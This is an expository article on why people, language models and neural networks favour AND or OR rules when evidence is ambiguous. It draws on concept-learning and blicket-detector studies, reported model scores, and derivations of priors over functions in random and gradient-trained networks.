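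So it seems to matter which side of the division has the positive label, but these gaps are only suggestive. The list contains "circle and not blue" twice, in 7th and 18th place, so differences of about ten places can arise by chance. The negation may also be difficult in itself.

In the last pair, people found "neither circle nor blue" harder than "circle or blue", even though the first is a conjunction of two absences and the second is a disjunction. We would expect the opposite if people favoured AND in general. They may favour only conjunctions of features that are present. Or absence may have been a complicated feature in this experiment, since "not blue" meant "green or yellow". "Blue or green" was about as easy as "circle and blue" despite being a disjunction, perhaps because with three colours it means "not yellow".

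People also seem to use more than the similarities between positive examples. Mathy and colleagues gave 54 students an exclusive-or task with rules such as "simple and dark, or complex and light". Making the shades and shapes more distinct makes the two kinds of positive object less alike, but also easier to tell from negative objects. If people relied mainly on what positive objects share, this should have made the task harder. Instead it became easier, which suggests that differences between the categories mattered more. The task used exclusive or and had equal numbers of positive and negative objects, so the result isn't direct evidence about AND and inclusive OR.

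### A prior preference for AND

Perhaps people expect conjunctions before they see any examples. In *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) built a model with this bias. (This is Noah Goodman, not the philosopher who invented grue.) In the model, a rule is a list of alternatives, each with its own set of conditions. An object belongs to the category if it meets all the conditions of at least one alternative.

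The model assigns each rule a prior probability, meaning its probability before any examples, by treating the entry as the output of a random process. At each step, the process either adds another sense or stops, and within each sense it either adds another condition or stops. The probabilities of these choices are unknown, so the model averages over all their possible values. A particular series with j choices to continue and k choices to stop therefore has probability j! k! / (j + k + 1)!.

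A AND B is one sense with two conditions:

- For the list of senses, the process continues once and stops once, which has probability 1/6.
- For the list of conditions, it continues twice and stops once, which has probability 1/12.

A OR B is two senses with one condition each:

- For the list of senses, the process continues twice and stops once, which has probability 1/12.
- For the lists of conditions, it continues twice and stops twice, which has probability 1/30.

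The products are 1/72 for AND and 1/360 for OR. The probability of choosing the particular features is the same for both, so the prior favours AND by 5 to 1. The examples don't change this ratio when both rules fit, because the model penalises a rule only for how many examples it gets wrong, whether positive or negative.

The ratio is close to the 7 to 1 that Abriola and colleagues found, but it depends on the format Goodman and colleagues chose. They could instead have written each rule as a list of requirements, each containing a list of alternatives. A AND B would then need two lists of alternatives and A OR B only one, so the prior would favour OR by 5 to 1. A preference for AND can follow from the way people represent rules, but we would need independent evidence that people use the same format as the model.

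Piantadosi and colleagues fitted both formats, along with several others, to their data. They estimated the probability of each decision from people's answers instead of averaging over all the possibilities. Both formats accounted for 89% of the variation in answers to sequences of examples that were not used in the fitting. The estimates made conjunctions more probable than disjunctions in both formats, so the preference seems to come from the data rather than the format.

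The strength of the preference for conjunctions is uncertain, however. It is weaker in the format with the best predictive score, which allows free combinations of AND, OR, NOT and two other connectives. Piantadosi and colleagues suggest that the stronger preference in the two restricted formats may be a sign of overfitting, where models match accidental details of the data. The experiment could not reliably distinguish between the best formats.

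Even an accurate estimate of the prior would not explain where it comes from. It may come from experience of the world. Members of many everyday categories share several features, as birds share feathers, beaks and wings, so people may have learned that looking for a combination of shared features usually works. The experiments on boxes are compatible with this but give little direct support. People preferred the conjunction in the first round, before they had any experience with the task, and the later rounds show that a recent success can change which features they use. It is not known whether a recent success can also change their preference between AND and OR. Abriola and colleagues propose testing this with a long series of problems where only one of the two connectives works, followed by a problem where both do.

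If the preference for AND comes from experience, it should depend on what people think they are learning about. When adults judge which objects cause an effect, they tend to assume that any one cause is enough, which is evidence against a general prior for AND.

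## How people and language models infer causes

The blicket detector is a machine that lights up and plays music when the right objects are on it. The objects that activate it are called blickets, and nobody can recognise one by its appearance. The psychologists Alison Gopnik and David Sobel used the detector in 2000 to study how young children learn about causes. An OR machine turns on when at least one blicket is on it, while an AND machine needs two at once. Each object is like a feature that is present when the object is on the machine.

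### Children and adults

In *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues (2014) tested whether people could learn how one set of blickets worked and apply the lesson to another. The second of their three experiments included 74 children, mostly aged four or five, and 82 adults. One group watched an AND machine, which stayed off for each object alone and turned on for one particular pair. Another group watched an OR machine, and a third saw no demonstration. Everyone then saw the same results for three new objects, D, E and F.

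| Objects on the machine | Number of times | Result |
|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | off |
| E | 1 | off |
| D and F | 2 | on |
| D, E and F | 1 | on |

Nobody saw F on its own. If the machine needs only one blicket, F must be a blicket and D is not. If it needs two, D and F are both blickets. A person's answer to whether D is a blicket therefore shows which kind of machine they have in mind.

After watching the AND machine, 92% of the children said that D was a blicket, but only 25% of the adults did. After watching the OR machine, 32% of the children and 11% of the adults said so. When the experimenters asked the AND group how to turn the machine on, 21 of the 25 children chose several objects, while 18 of the 28 adults chose one, so the adults weren't just using the word "blicket" more strictly.

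Adults seem to expect more than just machines to work this way. In the third experiment, the objects were flowers that could make a toy bear sneeze, and the demonstration again showed that two were needed. None of the 27 adults identified D as a cause. Most also said they would prevent the sneezing by removing only F, but this is weaker evidence, because removing F would work even if the bear sneezed only at both flowers together.

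Gopnik, O'Grady and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 266 older children and adolescents (*Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history*, 2017). After the AND demonstration, 56% of six- and seven-year-olds called D a blicket, as did 60% of nine- to eleven-year-olds and 28% of twelve- to fourteen-year-olds, who answered much like adults.

To explain the difference, Lucas and colleagues fitted a model in which the machine probably turns on once the number of blickets passes a threshold. This is an additive rule with equal weights and a gradual cut-off. A threshold between 0 and 1 means OR, and one between 1 and 2 means AND. The expectations that best matched the adults' answers had an average threshold of 0.2 and a variance of 0.05, compared with 1.2 and 1.9 for children. Adults were thus almost certain in advance that one blicket would be enough,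 while children considered a wide range of machines possible.

This doesn't mean that children prefer AND, since only 42% of them called D a blicket without a demonstration. *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* reports that both children and adults initially find combinations less likely, and that the age difference also appeared among low-income families in Peru. Children seem to share the adults' expectation but give it up more easily. Lucas and colleagues could not tell whether children hold it less firmly or are more willing to try out unlikely ideas.

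Psychologists call the adults' answer disjunctive because it assumes that any blicket works alone. For the new objects, however, this answer is equivalent to the single-feature rule F. The rule "D or F" did not fit the evidence because D had already failed on its own. Most adults therefore chose a single feature over a conjunction, which is different from choosing OR over AND.

### Adults who choose their own tests

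In these experiments, the experimenter decided what people saw. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) asked whether adults would do better if they could experiment. They gave 306 adults an online machine with four objects, calling the ones that worked "nexioms" so that nobody would recognise the task. One third chose their own tests and decided when to stop. Another third watched the tests and results of someone in the first group. The rest proposed tests but saw the results of another person's tests. Half of each group had an AND machine and half had an OR machine.

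Among the active adults, 34 of 51 identified both the nexioms and the rule for the AND machine, and 48 of 51 did for the OR machine. On AND machines, 69% of the active group identified the nexioms, compared with 45% of the observers, even though each observer had seen the same results as an active partner. Samiei and colleagues suggest that people learn more from tests that address the possibilities they themselves are considering.

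Among those who proposed tests but saw someone else's results, only 12% found the right objects, no better than the one-in-six chance of picking the right two of the four at random. The mismatch between their proposals and the results may have confused them.

So adults can learn a conjunctive rule, but they may still start out expecting OR. In the earlier experiments, the final evidence fitted two rules, so people had to rely on their expectations to answer. Adults who ran their own tests could continue until only one rule fitted. Samiei and colleagues also described both rules before asking people to choose between them, so nobody had to think of an AND machine unaided.

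### Whether AND needs more tests

The active adults ran an average of 9.6 tests on AND machines and 6.4 on OR machines. AND could be harder to learn even for someone with no preference between the rules, because a successful test can leave more possibilities open. As Samiei and colleagues point out, if an OR machine turns on for A alone, A must be a nexiom. If a machine turns on for A and B together, it may need only A, only B, both, or either one. These are the same four rules that the yellow lines and red gems leave open.

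Suppose someone starts by testing the four objects one at a time. On an OR machine with two nexioms, two tests succeed and two fail, which identifies both the rule and the nexioms. On an AND machine, all four tests fail. This rules out OR but leaves six possible pairs, and trying them one by one could take up to five more tests.

However, the extra work comes from testing single objects first. Someone could put all the objects on the machine except one, leaving out a different object each time. An AND machine turns off whenever a nexiom is missing, so four tests identify the nexioms. An OR machine stays on throughout, so all six pairs remain possible. By De Morgan's law, any strategy for one machine works equally well for the other if the objects on and off the machine are swapped.

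In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that calculates which move should reduce uncertainty the most. With four objects there are 16 possible sets of blickets and two rules, so 32 hypotheses. A test that rules out half of them provides one bit of information, and getting from 32 to one takes five bits. On machines with eight objects, where each move added or removed one object, the program needed an average of 12.7 moves for AND and 14.6 for OR, so AND isn't harder for an ideal tester.

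An AND rule can be harder than an OR rule for an ordinary learner to identify. A program that moved objects at random eliminated 94% of the hypotheses on OR machines and 88% on AND machines, perhaps because most objects were not on the machine at the start. The way people and language models search could therefore explain some of their greater difficulty with AND rules, even if they don't believe OR rules are more likely.

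Children sometimes test AND machines no more thoroughly than OR machines. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) let 85 four- and five-year-olds play with a machine and three objects, which allow seven combinations. Children who had seen demonstrations of both kinds of machine tried an average of 5.4 combinations under either rule. Those who had seen only ambiguous demonstrations tried an average of 3.9 on AND machines and 3.7 on OR machines. Children in all groups typically turned the machine on within half a minute and then played for several more minutes, so they were not just trying to turn it on.

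### Language models

Samiei and colleagues gave their four-object task to six language models, with 24 trials for each rule. The table shows how often the models and the active adults found both the objects and the rule.

| Participants | AND machines solved | OR machines solved |
|---|---|---|
| Active adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
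| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

All six models solved fewer AND machines than OR machines, although GPT-5's two failures on AND could easily be due to chance. GPT-5 solved 92% of the AND machines, while the adults solved 67%. Samiei and colleagues note that even strong models generally scored below the "top humans" on AND, but they defined that group as people with perfect scores, so no model could have beaten them.

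Newer models have superseded all six. More recent work suggests that agents built on language models still have trouble reasoning about causes, but it doesn't compare AND rules with OR rules. *CausalGame* (2026) reports that none of the agents tested showed reliable causal thinking. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) describes agents that could repair simulated biological networks but couldn't explain what had gone wrong. Someone can likewise turn on a blicket machine without knowing its rule, since putting every object on it works under either rule.

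To separate poor testing from poor reasoning, GX-Chen and colleagues gave several earlier models the results that their ideal program had collected, which were enough to identify the answer. The models did better on AND machines with these results than with those GPT-4o had collected, so poor testing was part of the problem. But GPT-4o still did worse on AND than on OR. In one case it wrote that object 2 had turned the machine on by itself, which was false, and concluded that object 5 was not a blicket. A bias toward OR seems to have distorted how it read the evidence, though what a model writes is not a reliable guide to how it reached its answer.

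DeepSeek's reasoning model, by contrast, was almost perfect when given the ideal results. Its score of 8 out of 24 in the later experiment may therefore be due more to which tests it chose and when it stopped. More reasoning did not reliably improve these choices. When GX-Chen and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of o3-mini and o4-mini, the models were slower to rule out hypotheses on AND machines.

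GX-Chen and colleagues also ran a text version of the experiment with D, E and F. Most models leaned towards OR even after seeing evidence of an AND machine, as adults do. The models did not choose any tests, and the final evidence fitted both rules, so this result is better evidence of a prior for OR than the scores in the table.

Their remedy was to have the model list many possible explanations, remove the duplicates and treat the rest as equally likely. They then asked the model to choose moves that would eliminate as many of these explanations as possible. With duplicates removed, a particular OR explanation counts the same as a particular AND explanation, even if the model generates it nine times as often. With enough explanations, the models did as well on AND as on OR. The models could evidently use conjunctive rules but did not generate them often enough.

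### Confirmation bias

Models may also test their guesses in ways that tend to confirm them. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Failing to Falsify* that models running relatively more incompatible tests, in which the model's current guess predicts a no, solved more blicket machines. When they prompted models to pick out a feature of their current guess and test its opposite, the share of machines that Qwen3-32B solved in its reasoning mode rose from 57% to 86%. Reasoning models gained about nine percentage points on average, while models without reasoning hardly changed. Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on a different guessing game also helped it with the machines.

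These scores combine AND, OR and exclusive-or machines, so they don't show whether the prompt reduced a preference for OR. A habit of running compatible tests would not obviously create such a preference. Suppose a model guesses A OR B when the truth is A AND B. Testing A alone is compatible with the guess, but the machine stays off, which refutes the guess. If the model guesses A AND B when the truth is A OR B, testing the two together will never reveal the mistake. Compatible tests can expose a guess that is too broad but not one that is too narrow, so this habit should leave mistaken ANDs uncorrected more often than mistaken ORs.

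### Whether the bias comes from human text

GX-Chen and colleagues speculate that models learn the preference for OR from text written by adults, or from later training on human instructions and preferences. Either would explain why the models resemble adults more than four-year-olds. But similar answers can have different causes, and the researchers leave testing for a causal link to future work.

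Other experiments suggest that training on human text doesn't produce a single style of causal reasoning. Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, gave people and four models problems in which two causes could lead to one effect. Among other things, they tested for "explaining away". If either strong wind or a burglar can set off an alarm, then learning that the wind was strong when it went off makes a burglar less likely, because the wind is enough to explain the alarm. If the alarm needed both, hearing it would mean that there was a burglar as well as wind. GPT-4o and Claude explained away, but GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro did not.

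*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) reports that models, like people, judge an effect more likely when more of its causes are present. This fits an OR rule with unreliable causes. If each cause independently produces the effect 80% of the time, the effect has a probability of 80% with one cause and 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96% with two. But the probability would also rise under an additive rule, so the pattern alone doesn't show that people or models use an OR rule.

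Even if models get the preference from text, it may reflect how the world works rather than a human error. Lucas and colleagues think it plausible that disjunctive causes are more common in the world than conjunctive ones. If so, text that describes the world accurately would teach a model to expect disjunctive causes. To test whether models learn the preference from text, researchers could train otherwise identical models on text with different proportions of AND and OR causes, then give them the same ambiguous machine.

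### Sorting and causal tasks compared

When people sorted boxes by a rule, 77 chose a conjunction and 11 a disjunction, yet adults who look for causes seem to expect disjunctions. The most likely reason is that people learning a category tend to look for what its members have in common, which is often a combination of features, while people explaining an effect tend to look for what produced it. Lucas and colleagues note that researchers who study adult causal reasoning commonly assume that each cause has an independent chance of producing the effect. Someone who assumes this has no reason to consider D a cause once F can explain why the machine turned on. This account is an inference from separate experiments, which also differed in many other ways.

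The conflict may also be smaller than it looks, because participants had different options. The sorters chose between AND and OR rules, while the adults in the blicket experiments chose between an AND rule and a single feature. Someone who prefers single features to AND rules, and AND rules to OR rules, would give the typical answer in both kinds of experiment. This order of preference also fits the last round of the sorting experiment, where most people followed only one of two combinations of features, several required both, and apparently nobody used a rule that accepted either one.

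An experiment with yellow lines and red gems could help decide between these explanations. One group would learn that the yellow lines are "daxes" and the red gems are not, and another would learn that the yellow lines turn on a machine and the red gems do not. Both groups would then judge a yellow gem and a red line. If it matters whether people are asked about a name or a cause, the first group should tend to reject both objects, while the second should expect at least one of them to work. If people simply prefer single features, both groups should tend to accept one object and reject the other.

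## What networks with random weights compute

A neural network computes some rule even before training, when its weights are still random. One set of random weights may accept every yellow object, while another rejects everything. We could draw the weights many times, keep only the networks that accept yellow lines and reject red gems, and count how many compute each of the four rules that fit. For a single unit, OR is more common than AND if 1 means that a feature is present, less common if 1 means that it is absent, and equally common in ±1 coding.

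### The prior over functions

The prior over functions gives each function the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes it. A crude way to train a network is to keep drawing random weights until the network gets every training example right. The probability of ending up with a rule f that fits then depends only on the prior. It is P(f) / P(data), where P(f) is the prior probability of f and P(data) is the combined prior probability of all the rules that fit. The rules that fit therefore keep the same odds relative to each other as they had in the prior.

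Nobody trains large networks by drawing random weights until some fit the data, but gradient descent might find similar rules. In 2019, Mingard and colleagues took a network with seven input features, which allow 128 inputs, and trained it repeatedly on 32 of them. They also drew random weights until the network fitted the same 32 examples. Most of the functions they looked at had similar probabilities under both methods. They suggest this is because priors differ by many orders of magnitude, so a function with a high prior takes up a much larger region of the possible weights, and gradient descent is more likely to end up there.

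Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), tested the idea by changing the prior. For some networks, drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution weakens the prior's preference for functions with short descriptions. They trained two versions of such a network to perfect accuracy on 64 of the 128 inputs, then tested them on the rest. The version with the stronger preference typically found functions simpler than the correct one, while the other typically found more complex functions. This second version also made many more mistakes when the correct function was simple. This is good evidence that the prior matters, but larger initial weights also change how training proceeds, so the prior may not be the only cause.

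The argument against relying on the prior is that gradient descent has its own bias. *On the inductive bias of neural networks for learning read-once DNFs* (Bronstein, Brutzkus and Globerson, 2022) studied rules made of several conjunctions joined by OR. Gradient methods found compact networks whose units matched the individual conjunctions, even though many networks without this structure also fitted the training examples perfectly. Training therefore differed from picking a fitting network at random. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) describes how certain networks tend to learn the terms of a function's polynomial in order of degree, lowest first, an order that is absent when a network is drawn at random.

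Mingard (2025) reports in a doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, that standard training approximates the random-draw method in wide networks. The approximation fails when networks learn features, that is, when training reshapes their hidden units to suit the task.

The prior also predicts the results of training only roughly. Mingard and colleagues describe its agreement with gradient descent as good "at least on the log scale". That is precise enough to predict which of two rules training will find if one is a million times more probable than the other, but not if it is only three times more probable, which is the kind of difference found between AND and OR.

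### A unit with a threshold of zero

The simplest network is a perceptron, a single unit that computes an additive rule. Mingard and colleagues proved that if the threshold is 0, features are coded as 0 or 1, and the weight distribution is symmetric around 0, the unit accepts exactly t of the 2ⁿ possible inputs with probability 2⁻ⁿ, for every t from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. The unit is as likely to accept nothing as to accept exactly half of the inputs. It can't accept all of them, because an object with no features has a sum of 0, which doesn't exceed the threshold.

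The proof treats the size and the sign of each weight separately. All 2ⁿ patterns of plus and minus signs are equally likely, so it is enough to show that, for any given sizes, each pattern gives a different t.

1. List every possible group of features, including the empty group, and add up the sizes of the weights in each. These totals are all different, except by a coincidence with probability zero.
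2. Let P be the group of features with positive weights. For any group S, consider the object whose features are those in P but not S, together with those in S but not P.
3. The features in P but not S add to this object's weighted sum, and the features in S but not P subtract from it. The result is the total for P minus the total for S, so the unit accepts the object exactly when S has the smaller total.
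4. Each S gives a different object, so t is the number of groups with a smaller total than P. Each sign pattern gives a different P, and therefore a different t.

With two features, suppose the weight for yellow has size 3 and the weight for line has size 1. If both weights are positive, the four kinds of object have totals of 0, 1, 3 and 4. The unit accepts the three kinds with totals above 0, so it computes A OR B. If only the weight for yellow is positive, it accepts the two yellow kinds and computes A. If only the weight for line is positive, it accepts only red lines, and if neither is, it accepts nothing. When the weight for line is the larger in size, the two features swap roles. OR therefore has a probability of 1/4 and each single-feature rule has a probability of 1/8. AND has a probability of 0, because two weights that are each 0 or less can't have a sum above 0.

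A unit with a threshold of 0 fits our training set whenever its two weights have a positive sum, which happens half the time. Among the units that fit, 50% compute OR and 25% compute each of the two single-feature rules.

This bias towards broad rules persists with more features. Suppose n features always occur together, so that a unit fits if the sum of all its weights is positive. The weighted sums for any object and its opposite, which has exactly the features that the object lacks, add up to the sum of all the weights, so at least one of the two sums is positive. Every unit that fits therefore accepts at least half of the possible inputs, and by the theorem such units accept about three quarters on average.

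The theorem also implies a bias towards low entropy. Each value of t has the same total probability, but far more functions accept about half of the inputs than accept almost none or almost all, so the few functions at the extremes are each more probable. With seven features, the only function that accepts everything except the object with no features is the disjunction of all seven, which has a probability of 1/128.

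Low entropy is only part of what makes a function probable, however. Among functions that accept exactly 64 of the 128 inputs, the seven most probable in Mingard and colleagues' samples were the single-feature rules. But these rules are probable only compared with other functions in that class. If the weights come from a uniform distribution centred on 0, each single-feature rule has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ/n! for n features, which is 1 in 645,120 for seven. The disjunction of all seven features is 720 times as probable as all the single-feature rules combined, whereas with two features the probabilities are equal.

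### A random threshold

Most networks have adjustable thresholds. Programmers usually implement a threshold as a "bias term", a number the unit adds to its weighted sum before comparing the result with 0. The bias term is the negative of the threshold and is unrelated to inductive bias.

If the two weights and the threshold all come from the same normal distribution centred on 0, we can calculate without an experiment how often a unit computes each rule. The three numbers are the coordinates of a point in space, and every direction from the centre is equally likely. Multiplying all three by the same positive number doesn't change the rule, so only the direction matters. The probability of a rule is therefore the share of a sphere's surface that its directions cover, known as its solid angle.

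Each kind of object defines a plane through the centre of the sphere, and the unit answers yes to that object on one side and no on the other. In ±1 coding, the four planes cut the surface into 14 regions, one for each rule that a single unit can compute. Eight regions are triangles and six are squares, as on a cuboctahedron, a cube with its corners cut off at the midpoints of its edges. AND and OR each correspond to a triangle, and each single-feature rule corresponds to a square.

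Every angle of these triangles is arccos(1/3), or 70.53°. The area of a triangle on a sphere is the sum of its angles minus 180°, and on the same scale the whole surface is 720°. Each triangle therefore covers (3 × 70.53 − 180)/720 = 4.39% of the sphere. The six squares divide the rest equally, so each covers 10.82%. Two triangles and two squares fit the training set, and together they cover 30.4% of the sphere. AND and OR each make up 4.39/30.4 = 14.4% of this area, and each single-feature rule makes up 35.6%.

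In 0/1 coding, the planes meet at different angles:

- The unit fits the training set if the threshold is positive and less than the sum of the weights. These directions form a wedge of 54.74° out of 360°, or 15.20% of the sphere.
- It computes OR if the threshold is positive and both weights exceed it. All three numbers are positive with probability 1/8, and the threshold is then the smallest with probability 1/3, so OR covers 1/24, or 4.17%.
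- It computes AND if the threshold is above each weight but below their sum. This region is a triangle with angles of 120°, 35.26° and 35.26°, which covers 10.53/720, or 1.46%.

The single-feature rules share the rest equally. Dividing by 15.20% gives the second row of the table, and swapping the meanings of 0 and 1 gives the third.

| Coding | AND | OR | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 14.4% | 14.4% | 35.6% | 35.6% |
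| 0/1, where 1 means present | 9.6% | 27.4% | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| 0/1, where 1 means absent | 27.4% | 9.6% | 31.5% | 31.5% |

The coding affects whether OR is more likely than AND. Suppose yellow has a weight of 1 and line has a weight of 0.6. In 0/1 coding with 1 for presence, a threshold between 0 and 0.6 gives OR, one between 0.6 and 1 gives the rule "yellow", and one between 1 and 1.6 gives AND. The ranges for OR and AND are equally wide, but the threshold is more likely to fall in the range for OR because the normal distribution is densest near 0. In ±1 coding, a threshold between −1.6 and −0.4 gives OR and one between 0.4 and 1.6 gives AND. These ranges are equally far from 0, so the two rules are equally likely. A threshold between −0.4 and 0.4 gives the rule "yellow", because yellow has the larger weight.

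The preference for OR in 0/1 coding therefore depends on thresholds that start near 0. If thresholds vary much more widely than weights, all thresholds that fit the training data are about equally likely. The shares then approach 20.7% for AND, 20.7% for OR and 29.3% for each single-feature rule in all three codings.

### Hidden layers

Most networks have hidden layers between the inputs and the output. A common type of hidden unit, the ReLU, outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and 0 otherwise. Mingard and colleagues proved that adding a ReLU layer to a network with infinitely wide layers and no bias terms never raises the average entropy of the functions that random weights produce, and usually lowers it.

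This happens because each ReLU layer makes the network respond more similarly to different inputs. In a very wide random network, the outputs for any set of objects follow a joint normal distribution, so the correlations between them determine how often each rule occurs. A ReLU layer changes a correlation of cos θ between two objects to (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π. A correlation of −1 becomes 0, and a correlation of 0 becomes 0.32. Applying this formula to our four kinds of object, with every threshold at 0, gives the following shares among the networks that fit. In the 0/1 coding, 1 stands for presence.

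| Hidden layers | AND (0/1) | OR (0/1) | A (0/1) | AND (±1) | OR (±1) | A (±1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| One | 3% | 57% | 20% | 23% | 23% | 27% |
| Limit of very many | 0% | 100% | 0% | 32% | 32% | 18% |

The share for B is the same as for A. In ±1 coding, a yellow gem is (1, −1) and a red line is (−1, 1). A single unit with a threshold of 0 gives these two objects opposite answers, so it can follow only one of the features. With hidden layers, the two objects are more likely to get the same answer, as they do under both AND and OR. In 0/1 coding, the output for a red gem is always 0, which means no. As the number of layers grows, a network that accepts yellow lines becomes almost certain to accept yellow gems and red lines too.

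These are only the networks that fit. In 0/1 coding, half of random networks fit, whatever their depth, because a red gem always gets a no and a yellow line gets a yes half the time. In ±1 coding, very few deep networks fit, because almost all of them give the same answer to every input.

A hidden layer also lets a network build a rule out of parts. *Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2026) explains how to read a formula such as "(A and B) or (C and D) or E" as a two-layer network. Each unit in the first layer checks one conjunction, and the output unit returns yes if any conjunction is true. Any rule can be written in this format, called disjunctive normal form, and Mingard and colleagues used that fact to show that one hidden layer of 2ⁿ⁻¹ units can compute every function of n features.

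*Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks with discrete weights, where each network corresponds to exactly one such formula. According to Mingard's thesis, a function's prior probability under these networks falls exponentially with the length of its shortest formula. This clearly favours the single-feature rule, which needs one hidden unit with one input. AND needs one hidden unit with two inputs, while OR needs two hidden units with one input each. AND and OR therefore tie if length counts only features, but AND is shorter if length also counts hidden units.

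Any such advantage for AND would come from the format. The same format made conjunctions five times as probable as disjunctions in Goodman and colleagues' model of human learning, and the opposite format reversed the odds. An ordinary network isn't restricted to either format, because a hidden unit can compute OR directly if its threshold is low enough. Mingard, Seier and colleagues also trained their networks with a Monte Carlo algorithm, which relies on random sampling, so these networks may learn differently from those trained by gradient descent.

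### Random transformers

Transformers read sequences, which can vary in length. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) studied transformers with random weights that read strings of 0s and 1s. They define a string's sensitivity as the number of positions where flipping the bit would change the transformer's output.

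They proved that a random transformer almost surely has strings with a sensitivity of 0 once the inputs are long enough. If the transformer is wide enough for its depth, the guaranteed number of such strings also grows with the length of the input. A function chosen by tossing a coin for each string has at least one such string only about 63% of the time, so random transformers favour low sensitivity more than randomly chosen functions do.

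This counts against single-feature rules. If the answer depends only on the first bit, flipping that bit always changes the answer and flipping any other bit never does, so every string has a sensitivity of 1. A random transformer therefore has no chance of computing this rule on all sufficiently long inputs. The theorem doesn't rule out AND or OR. AND gives yes only when the first two bits are both 1, so no single flip changes the answer for a string that starts with 00. OR gives yes when at least one of them is 1, so no single flip changes the answer for a string that starts with 11. A quarter of all strings have a sensitivity of 0 under each rule, so AND and OR are again equal on this measure.

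However, the theorem doesn't specify how long an input has to be, and it requires the output to clear a fixed margin on every string. When Kövér and colleagues trained transformers on 100-bit strings, every model learned the first-bit rule perfectly. The models also learned the majority rule, under which many strings have a sensitivity of 0, but failed to learn the parity rule, under which no strings do.

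Success on the first-bit rule shows that training can find a rule the theory disfavours, at least at practical lengths. It doesn't show what a transformer would do with an ambiguous training set, because 10,000 random strings make it clear that only the first bit matters. Someone could test this by training a transformer on strings whose first two bits are always equal, then checking how it answers strings that start with 01 or 10.

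### When AND and OR must tie

In ±1 coding, AND and OR have the same prior regardless of the number of layers or the type of hidden unit. Reversing the signs of the first layer's weights is equivalent to swapping presence and absence in every input, and reversing the signs of the final weights and threshold swaps yes and no. By De Morgan's law, doing both turns any network that computes AND into one that computes OR. If positive and negative values are equally likely in the first and last layers, the two networks are equally probable, and so are the two rules.

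The argument fails with 0/1 coding because reversing a weight's sign doesn't turn a 0 into a 1. It works for a transformer if the vectors that represent 0 and 1 are drawn at random from the same distribution, because swapping them then doesn't change the probabilities.

People sorting boxes preferred AND to OR by 7 to 1, apparently because they treated the answers yes and no differently. A random network with a symmetric final layer treats the two answers alike, so only the way its inputs are coded can make it favour one rule over the other. When presence is coded as 1, as is usual, a single unit with a random threshold favours OR by 2.8 to 1.

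If the prior largely determines what training finds, networks trained on yellow lines and red gems should tend towards OR when 1 means present and towards AND when 1 means absent. They should also often follow a single feature, at least if they have few layers. But the prior does not reflect how gradient descent changes the weights. A random draw usually gives two features unequal weights, whereas training on features that always occur together changes both weights by the same amount.

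## How gradient training combines features that always occur together

When the features yellow and line always occur together, training changes their weights equally, because each change is proportional to the feature's value and the two values are equal in every example. If a unit starts with its weights at zero, its output therefore can't come to depend on only one of the two features, although the output of most units with random weights that fit the same examples does. Whether the unit learns AND or OR depends on how engineers code the features and on how many of the examples are positive.

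### One unit and two features

A single unit computes the score w₁a + w₂b + c, where a stands for yellow, b for line and c is the bias. A positive score means yes, and the unit's probability of yes is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Training minimises the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the score if the correct answer is yes and the negative of the score if it is no. This loss gets closer to 0 as s grows but never reaches it, so training keeps raising the scores of yellow lines and lowering those of red gems.

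Suppose that a share p₁ of the examples are yellow lines and a share p₀ are red gems, that all the weights start at zero, and that each training step is very small. In 0/1 coding, with 1 for presence, we can then work out the score of a yellow gem:

1. Let P be the push from yellow lines, which is p₁ times the probability that the unit still gives to the wrong answer. Let N be the same quantity for red gems.
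2. Yellow lines raise w₁, w₂ and c, each at rate P. Red gems have neither feature, so they only lower c, at rate N.
3. A yellow gem's score is w₁ + c, which changes at rate 2P − N. It rises while 2P is larger than N and falls while 2P is smaller, so it settles where 2P = N.
4. Late in training, P is close to p₁e^(−s₁) and N is close to p₀e^(s₀), where s₁ and s₀ are the scores of yellow lines and red gems. Setting 2P equal to N gives s₁ + s₀ = ln(2p₁/p₀).
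5. This sum is also w₁ + w₂ + 2c, which is twice the score of a yellow gem because the two weights are equal. The yellow gem's score therefore tends to ½ ln(2p₁/p₀).

A red line gets the same score. In ±1 coding, the two weights cancel for a yellow gem, so its score is c. Yellow lines raise c at rate P and red gems lower it at rate N. By the same reasoning, c approaches ½ ln(p₁/p₀).

| Share of positive examples | 0/1, where 1 means present | ±1 | 0/1, where 1 means absent |
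|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.04 (OR) | 0.69 (OR) | 0.35 (OR) |
| 50% | 0.35 (OR) | 0 (tie) | −0.35 (AND) |
| 33% | 0 (tie) | −0.35 (AND) | −0.69 (AND) |
| 20% | −0.35 (AND) | −0.69 (AND) | −1.04 (AND) |
| 10% | −0.75 (AND) | −1.10 (AND) | −1.45 (AND) |

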